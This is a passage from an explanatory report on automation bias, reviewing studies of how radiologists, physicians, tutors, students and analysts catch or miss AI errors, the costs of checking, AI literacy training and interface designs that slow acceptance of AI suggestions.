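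AI use is probably growing, at least among people without lawyers. *Pro Se Automation* found that their share of US federal civil cases, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from about 11% historically to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. AI is a plausible reason, but how many of these people used it is unknown.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. But one detector marked anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. If 10 of 1,000 complaints had fake citations, all of them AI-assisted, the error rate among AI-assisted complaints would be 10% if the detector marked 10% of the complaints as AI-written, and about 1% if it marked 98%.

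Audits of papers at least cover a known number of papers, but how many of those were written with AI is unknown. If 1% of papers in a field contain a fake reference, the field could have a few careless AI users or many careful ones who occasionally miss one.

Fabricated references are also an unreliable sign of other AI errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that hadn't asked for any. A market forecast written with AI may therefore have no references to check, even if its figures are wrong. Deloitte's team had also used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the department's consent, to help analyse the penalty system's code. Rudge could tell that his colleagues hadn't written books attributed to them, but a reader would have needed access to the code to find a mistake in the team's analysis.

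Better tools may also change which errors survive. Tay reports that academic search tools, which retrieve real papers before writing an answer, have largely stopped inventing references. They can still misread the papers they retrieve. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem in legal filings is now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A clerk can learn from one search that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to discover that the judge never decided what the brief claims.

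## Expertise and the ability to catch AI errors

A lawyer who has relied on a decision for years may notice at once that an AI-drafted brief misstates it, while a trainee would have to read the whole judgment. Experts may still miss AI errors, though, because "expert" can mean someone who knows the subject, someone who has done the task many times, or someone who knows AI tools well, and the same person may not be all three.

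If an AI drafts a hospital discharge letter with too high a dose of a blood thinner, a doctor who knows the drug can spot the error and write the right dose. An administrator who has checked thousands of such letters may not know the right dose, but may query it anyway because mistakes often turn up in doses. The administrator could also have learned to skim, if nearly all those letters were fine. Someone who knows AI tools will remember that a model's wrong doses can read as fluently as its right ones. That might make them slower to accept anything the AI writes, but it won't help them identify the wrong dose or correct it.

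Experiments often can't separate the effects of knowledge and practice. Perry and colleagues recorded both security classes and programming experience, but the more experienced developers in Jost and colleagues' study may have avoided more flaws because of their knowledge, their practice, or both.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) compared radiologists at three levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

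| Experience | Right when suggestion was correct | Right when suggestion was wrong | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists lost far less accuracy than the others but still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. Moderate experience helped little with overall accuracy, but it helped more when the suggested category was too high, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests. On the study's measure of how strongly these too-high suggestions biased ratings, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, inexperienced readers were also less confident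 in their own ratings, which may be one reason they deferred to the AI.

As in Qazi's trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, the losses come from a comparison with receiving correct advice, not with working alone, so part of the inexperienced readers' larger loss may just come from not having correct advice to help them.

The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. A radiologist might start out thinking the system equally likely to be right 70% of the time or 95% of the time. A 70% system would get ten in a row right about 3% of the time, and a 95% system about 60% of the time. A radiologist who could tell that all ten were correct should therefore be about 95% sure of having the better system. But only 28 of the next 40 suggestions (70%) were correct.

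Some of the radiologists' deference was therefore a sensible response to misleading evidence. They might have caught more errors without the opening run of correct suggestions. But a good commercial tool would build up a much longer record of correct suggestions, so the run makes the experiment more realistic in one respect. Because every radiologist saw the run, its effect can't be separated from that of the wrong suggestions. For the same reason, it can't fully explain the gap between novices and experts, though it may have impressed novices more.

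### Where specialists did better

Very experienced readers resisted the AI's errors in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without the marks and 14 with them, and very experienced readers in 19 both times.

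There were only three readers at each level, so the three experts may not be typical. They still found something suspicious in 11 of the 30 readings, with or without the AI. These figures cover only false marks, which a reader can inspect. Sánchez's breast-screening readers missed cancers when the tool failed to mark them, which is a harder problem.

In a much larger study, led by Orson Xu and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong advice with an explanation cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know,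 while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement, so their resistance depended partly on having thought about the case first.

Specialists may also gain less from an AI that is right. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels from recent graduates of residency to consultant hematologists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records, first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning.

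The AI model's lists of suggested diagnoses significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians, but not that of specialists. Yu and colleagues call a list that lacks the right diagnosis a biased response, and physicians who received one often failed to improve or did worse. Such omissions may be common, since a preview version of the same model left out the right diagnosis in about 30% of cases in a separate test on 158 patients' records, though newer models may do better.

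The specialists may have already known the information the model could provide, or they may have dismissed it. With only 35 cases at each level, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The physicians learned the true diagnosis after each case, feedback that doctors seldom get so quickly, and this may have made them better at judging when to distrust the model.

### Catching errors or ignoring advice

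An expert who rejects more wrong suggestions may be good at spotting errors or may just reject more of everything. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has figures that distinguish the two. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of talent. Everyone first took a short lesson on the subject. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time, and the first few were always right, as in the mammogram experiment.

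| | Tutors | Online recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI verdicts | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| d′ | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The last row applies the earlier formula to the group averages. Tutors caught more of GPT-4's errors because they rejected more of its verdicts, both right and wrong. They were no better at telling the two apart. The same was true when GPT-4 also explained its verdict in words, highlighted parts of the text, or did both.

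Rejecting more advice lowered the tutors' accuracy because most of the advice was good. If both groups kept behaving this way, GPT-4 would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time for the tutors to be more accurate. But without AI, the tutors did no better than the online recruits, so they were a poor test of subject knowledge. They seem to have been as sceptical as experts without having the better judgement that would justify it.

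Among the radiologists, by contrast, inexperienced readers gave a wrong BI-RADS rating in 20.3% of the cases where the AI's suggestion was correct, which means they rejected those suggestions. They corrected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions. Very experienced readers rejected 17.7% of the correct suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones. Their advantage probably comes from being better able to read the mammogram themselves, since it can't come from ignoring more advice.

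### The quality of the advice

Experience may matter less than whether the AI is right. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) had 223 physicians and nurses judge from pictures of wounds whether the surrounding skin was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). Participants judged the pictures first without AI and then with recommendations, some of them wrong, based on an image-recognition model. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking and colleagues, describes a similar experiment in which participants knew they would get recommendations but not that these could be wrong.

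The odds of a right decision were ten times as high when the AI's recommendation was correct as when it was wrong. Participants who had done well without AI had 2.44 times the others' odds of deciding correctly. The figure was 1.89 for those with longer work experience and 1.40 for those with relevant formal qualifications. Trust in AI made no significant difference. The overall effect of adding the AI's recommendations was unclear, because correct ones raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it.

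Kücking and colleagues describe the main result as people being ten times more likely to decide correctly, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, repeat it as a tenfold rise in probability. Probability could only rise tenfold if people with wrong recommendations were right at most 10% of the time. A tenfold rise in odds is possible from any starting point below 100%, and if someone is right 30% of the time with wrong recommendations, it would raise that to 81%. Longer experience, at 1.89 times the odds, would raise it from 30% to 45%.

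The odds ratios for experience and qualifications cover right and wrong recommendations together. They show that experienced people made better decisions, but not that experience made them especially resistant to wrong advice.

The mammogram figures also suggest that the AI's accuracy matters more than the reader's experience. If an AI were wrong about 50 of 1,000 mammograms and readers behaved as they did in the experiment, very experienced readers would misjudge about 27 of those 50 and inexperienced readers about 40. If the AI were wrong about only 25, inexperienced readers would misjudge about 20. Halving the AI's error rate would therefore prevent more of these mistakes than replacing every inexperienced reader with a very experienced one, as long as readers didn't start checking the AI's answers less.

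### Teaching people about AI

Employers can't quickly turn novices into specialists, but they can teach people how AI systems work and fail, often called AI literacy. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite two older studies that gave some reason to think this teaching could help. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who were extremely familiar with it. In a 2023 experiment, a five-minute text reduced both reliance on wrong advice and rejection of correct advice.

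Puppart and Aru tested a similar text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen students, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, and four of those answers were wrong.

Students who had read the longer text adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected significantly more of the correct answers, 36.8% compared with 19.1%. The text seems to have made them warier without helping them see which answers were wrong. It also made them feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The sample was small, so the text may still have affected how often students adopted wrong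 answers.

On the puzzles, students across both groups rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose among the four remaining options. They picked the right one only 22 times (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Knowing about AI can help someone reject an answer, but they still need to understand the maths to correct it.

Longer training with practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned why fluent answers can be wrong and practised judging and improving a chatbot's responses. Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, worked on six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information, which tended to produce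 poor answers.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the others did (74.4% against 79.2%). After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but their final scores were only slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3).

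This suggests that practice can teach people to question poor output without making them reject everything. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Also, the main problem in the task was missing information, and a pupil who notices a vague answer may still miss a specific false one.

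For professionals, the evidence is thinner. Flawed advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The intelligence analysts' course helped them recognise AI-generated images, which is a different skill from finding a mistake in a report. Training can also work by improving what the AI produces, but Koyuturk and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and concluded that literacy and prompting alone may not be enough.

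People's opinions of their own AI skills are a poor guide to whether training has worked. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores (r = 0.01). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than others did.

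### Losing the skill to check

Using AI may also erode the expertise people need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez reviews a study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study compared two periods, not randomized groups, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop.

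Liu and colleagues worry more about what they call "never-skilling": trainees might never learn to diagnose if an AI proposes diagnoses before they can work them out themselves. This is still mostly a hypothesis, because testing it would mean following trainees for years and comparing those who learned with and without AI.

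## Time pressure and the cost of checking

Someone who knows enough to catch an AI's mistake still has to decide to look for it, and looking takes time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong answers from an AI have often weighed the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, though not always consciously. They describe this account in words. In a simple mathematical form, a person checks when:

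p × d × L > k

p is the person's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, and d is the chance that checking would reveal the error. L is the loss if the error gets through, and k is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check would prevent.

Suppose an analyst receives AI summaries of customer calls. Checking one takes her 6 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through adds 120 minutes of work later. If she thinks 10% of the summaries are wrong, she can expect a check to save an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 120 = 9.6 minutes, which is more than the 6 minutes it takes. If she thinks 5% are wrong, the expected saving is only 4.8 minutes, so checking isn't worth the time. The break-even error rate is 6.25%. This calculation assumes that she knows the true error rate.

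| AI's error rate | Average saving from a check | Does she check? | Errors left per 1,000 summaries | Average cost per summary, including later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 min | Yes | 20 | 8.4 min |
| 7% | 6.7 min | Yes | 14 | 7.7 min |
| 5% | 4.8 min | No | 50 | 6.0 min |
| 1% | 1.0 min | No | 10 | 1.2 min |

When the error rate falls from 7% to 5%, the number of surviving errors more than triples because the analyst stops checking. She is still better off, because skipping the checks saves her more time than she loses to the extra errors. Without checks, the error rate would have to fall below 1.4% for fewer errors to survive than at 7% with checks.

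Nobody does this calculation for every summary, and the analyst could be wrong about any of the four quantities. Since p is her own estimate, a fluent, confidently worded summary might lower it without being any more accurate.

### Changing the costs and benefits

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose suggestions were right 80% of the time. The researchers measured the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which in this task is the survival rate of AI errors.

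In the first experiment, which had 340 participants, those who saw only the AI's suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Other participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest ones, which took the most work to solve alone.

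People accepted more wrong suggestions when the explanation was a list of written directions ("left, up, right") than when it was a highlighted route. In a small extension, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong suggestions. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the first experiment because the researchers recruited the extra groups later instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

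To test the effect of a larger reward, the researchers gave 114 people a bonus for each correct answer, 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents.

These results support the k and L parts of the formula. They are weaker evidence about d, because a larger maze both takes longer to check and makes the mistake easier to miss. They don't test p, because the AI's accuracy stayed the same. Checking a maze gives a definite answer, while someone who checks a market forecast may still be unsure afterwards, even if source links make the check quicker.

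Skitka's flight task is harder for this account to explain. Her students only had to glance at a gauge, and they thought the aid was less reliable than it really was, so both k and p should have favored checking. Perhaps glancing took more effort than it seems, because the students were also tracking a moving target, or perhaps they didn't care much about the result. But if we treat every failure to check as proof that checking wasn't worth the effort, the account can explain anything. It is useful mainly when researchers change one of the quantities and see whether people behave differently.

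### Working against the clock

A deadline should discourage checking, because it leaves less time for it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested this with 28 pathology staff, including pathologists and trainees. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimates shown. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumor cells needed for a certain DNA test.

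In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), someone who had been right on their own ended up on the wrong side of 25% along with the AI. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. But people moved further towards the AI's estimates with the countdown. On a measure similar to the weight of advice, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of work, also reports greater reliance under time pressure.

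Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the harmful changes more severe, because the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance. The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, since people's estimates can vary from one session to the next and nobody judged the images twice without AI to measure that variation. The denominator of the 7% also includes images that the AI got right, so the rate of harmful switching when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

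A countdown also differs from the time pressure pathologists usually face, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, comes from having many specimens to get through. Someone with a ten-second limit gains nothing by finishing in six, but someone with fifty more cases waiting can use those four seconds for the next one. A heavy workload might therefore discourage checking more than a countdown does, but this experiment can't show that.

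### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three main experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but its age matters little here because the researchers controlled its answers.

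The table shows the share of puzzles that people got right in the first and third experiments.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include puzzles on which people could have used the chatbot but didn't. In the first experiment, these were nearly half of the total. When people did use the chatbot in that experiment, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. They would have made some of those mistakes without it, because people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves.

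The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people working without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy to 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for those with unlimited time. But it didn't make people more likely to follow bad advice. Those who used the chatbot followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without the limit. Perhaps this is because using the chatbot took up some of the 30 seconds, whereas the pathologists could see the AI's estimate straight away.

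The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they used the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (7.8% compared with 12.4%). By the earlier formula, their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others, so they weren't just more suspicious of every answer.

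The experiment never offered the money and the feedback separately, so it can't show which one helped. The money raised the stakes, L. The feedback probably raised p by showing people that the chatbot was often wrong. Outside an experiment, people often don't get this kind of feedback. An analyst, for example, may never find out that a figure in her report was wrong.

Even with both incentives and feedback, people given wrong advice were about 19 points less accurate than they were without the chatbot, compared with 12 points in the group with neither. The drop was larger in the motivated group because it got more answers right without the chatbot.

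Shaw and Nave see AI as a third system of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents their theory as important for managers. Much of their participants' behavior also fits a simpler explanation, that people avoid effort when little depends on it. Participants in the first experiment earned no bonus for being right, and those in the third rejected more bad advice when they had an incentive to and could learn from their mistakes.

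### Better AI and less effort

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers. That fits the idea that people check less when they think an error is less likely, but people who trust AI may also differ from others in many other ways. Kücking and colleagues found no significant effect of trust on judgements about wounds.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell’Acqua, 2022) tested how an AI's quality affects the people who use it. Dell’Acqua started with a mathematical model in which people make less effort as the AI improves, so a person with a better AI can do worse than a person with a weaker one. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications, and gave AI recommendations to some of the recruiters, chosen at random. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability (Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*,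 2024). The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell’Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgements with test scores.

According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and followed its recommendations uncritically. They also made worse judgements than those with the weaker AI, who stayed more alert and improved over time. The HBS AI Institute quotes the paper's warning about an AI that "appears too high quality", so the risk depends on how good people think the AI is.

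The formula predicts the drop in effort. The recruiters may have behaved sensibly even though quality also dropped. The analyst in the earlier example let more errors through when her AI improved, but she was better off overall because she saved time. Whether the recruiters were better off depends on what their time was worth. An employer who wanted the best candidates would probably have preferred more effort.

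The AI in this experiment recommended candidates and didn't write anything. People might react differently to a better writing tool, since they could also notice mistakes in the text it produced.

### The cost of correcting a draft

If a check finds a mistake, someone has to correct it. If this takes f minutes, a check is worthwhile only when:

p × d × (L − f) > k

If correcting a summary took the analyst 30 minutes, the break-even error rate would rise from 6.25% to 8.3%.

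Dartmouth's claim that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves comes from a study that didn't time any physicians. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a clinician would change. They had 146,000 conversations containing replies written by clinicians, but they set aside nearly all of them to train models and ran the evaluation on sets of 100 to 300 messages. Software compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply and calculated the additions and deletions needed to turn the draft into the reply.

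Drafts from the best models reduced the estimated editing by 25% to 26%, but using one clinician's reply as the draft for another reduced it by only 24%. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes. The research on anchoring also suggests that a doctor given a draft may keep sentences she wouldn't have written, so the method probably overstates how much she would edit.

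The paper cites earlier studies in which drafts saved little time, and Dartmouth leaves measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will save a lot of time only once doctors need to edit less than 30% of the content. If they need to edit 75%, he thinks writing from scratch may be quicker.

A doctor who wants to ask a question first may have to delete most of an AI draft that offers an assessment instead. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Without special instructions or training, the three smaller models in the study included questions about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, while clinicians included them in 36% of their replies. The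 models' drafts included a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians' replies.

In an invented example, a doctor needs 4 minutes to write a reply to a patient. Checking an AI draft against the patient's record takes 3 minutes, and half of the drafts need another 2 minutes of corrections, so a checked draft also takes 4 minutes on average. If she reads the draft for 30 seconds and sends it, she saves 3.5 minutes. She saves time only by not checking, which may be one reason physicians send flawed drafts.

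### Reviewing twenty edits at once

The more work an AI does before anyone looks at it, the more there is to check. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tested models on pairs of tasks that cancel each other out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. A perfect model would have restored the original, so software could measure the damage after each pair. With no human review, leading models damaged an average of 25% of a document's content, which gives an idea of what a reviewer might face.

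After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the originals, compared with 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6's and 71.5% for GPT-5.4's. Longer documents degraded more. However, 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points in a single pair of tasks. Between these failures, the models often made almost no mistakes, which makes spot checks unreliable. If one pair of tasks out of ten goes badly wrong, a reviewer who checks three pairs at random has a 30% chance of finding it. Otherwise, she will see three good results and may decide that the model doesn't need checking.

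The strongest models mostly corrupted content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it. A reviewer could notice missing ledger entries by counting what's there, but would have to read the entries to find a wrong amount. In real work she also couldn't just compare the final document with the original, because the edits were supposed to change it. Reading every change may take so long that she prefers to accept them all at once.

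In *Further Notes*, a later clarification, Microsoft Research describes the test as a stress test with limited human checking and points out that commercial systems can add automatic checks. Newer models may also do less damage, as OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test in 16 months.

### When not checking makes sense

It can be reasonable to accept an AI's answer without checking it, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet in the first experiment, where people had little reason to try hard, those with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, compared with 46% for those without it. In the third experiment, people given incentives and feedback did no better with access to the chatbot (63.3% right) than without it (64.2%).

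Not checking is harder to defend when people misjudge the quantities in the formula. Someone who thinks an AI is wrong 1% of the time when it is really wrong 10% of the time will skip worthwhile checks. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident in their answers whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so they had little sense of when a check was most needed.

Even someone who judges everything correctly may check less than would be best for the organization, because other people often bear part of the loss. When Deloitte's staff missed fabricated references, for example, the firm had to repay part of its fee. Suppose an error takes up 30 minutes of the analyst's time and 90 minutes of her colleagues'. At an error rate of 10%, a check saves her an average of 2.4 minutes but takes her 6, so she skips it. For the firm as a whole, the same check saves 9.6 minutes.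 The firm could change this by giving her time for checks or making her deal with the errors herself, but not by telling her to be more careful.

People can also check more than their employers would like. A doctor who could lose her license over one mistake may do this, especially if the hospital pays for her time.

An organization also has to consider that a model can repeat the same error for many users, each of whom sees only one minor problem. Checks also show how often the AI is wrong, so if everyone stops checking because it has been reliable, nobody may notice when an update makes it worse. The organization could have someone check a small random sample of the output, even when no single check would be worth the user's time.

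## Interfaces that slow acceptance

AI writing assistants often return a list of suggested changes and ask whether to make all of them. Accepting all the changes in a list of eight takes one click, while picking out the good ones takes eight judgements and several clicks. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, some will accept everything. Designers can reduce this difference in effort with cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer.

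In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos took the idea of adding a step to slow acceptance from medicine. Doctors use checklists and short "time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. In an AI interface, the step can come before or after the answer appears, and people can complete any version of it without checking anything.

| Design | What the person has to do | How to get through it without checking |
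|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Give an answer before seeing the AI's | Guess, then switch to the AI's answer |
| Delayed display | Wait for the AI's answer | Think about something else |
| Display on request | Click to see the AI's answer | Click every time |
| Item-by-item choice | Accept or reject each suggestion | Accept each one in turn |
| Written reasons | Explain each choice | Write the same few words each time |
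| Questions about assumptions | Say what the AI took for granted | Pick any answer |

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the pictures, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

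Some participants saw this advice immediately, and one version included a note when the AI was uncertain. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
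| Repeated the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw wrong advice immediately, but people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI. For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement, the share who followed the AI's mistake fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

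Across all the pictures, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% of the time with immediate advice. Since the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, they probably hurt a little when it was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and about 72% with immediate advice. The forcing designs may therefore have made people more reluctant to follow advice, whether it was good or bad.

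Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between, for example, making people wait for a suggestion and making them answer first.

The evidence is mixed for the claim in the paper's summary that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That might be because an easy design makes people both like the system and become careless, or because people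 who trust an AI follow more of its advice.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people in the upper half of the scale, the forcing designs cut the share who repeated the AI's mistake from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helps people who like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and others.

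That conclusion is plausible, but a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, the rate of choosing the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the half who enjoyed thinking more and from 9% to 26% in the other half. The half who enjoyed thinking more liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, while the other half rated both about the same.

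### Asking for written reasons

None of these designs had people explain why they agreed with the AI. Tao and colleagues tested this with students in a data science course at a US university, who had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1's eight suggestions, four of them flawed, all appeared on one screen, and the model then revised the draft to include the ones students accepted. Students often accepted flawed suggestions for reasons that sounded sensible in general.

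| Flaw | What the suggestion recommended | A typical reason for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Citing a made-up or misapplied theory, with fictitious references | More evidence is always good |
| Decontextualization | Adding an irrelevant source of data | More data makes findings more credible |
| Invalid inference | Drawing an illogical conclusion from possible results | A proposal should discuss its possible results |
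| Genre mismatch | Putting the hypothesis after a long background passage | The text would flow better |

Tao and colleagues randomly assigned students to groups. The main comparison was between 65 students who accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each choice. Everyone saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

| | Choice only | Choice and written reason |
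|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions adopted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions adopted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| d′ | 0.5 | 1.3 |

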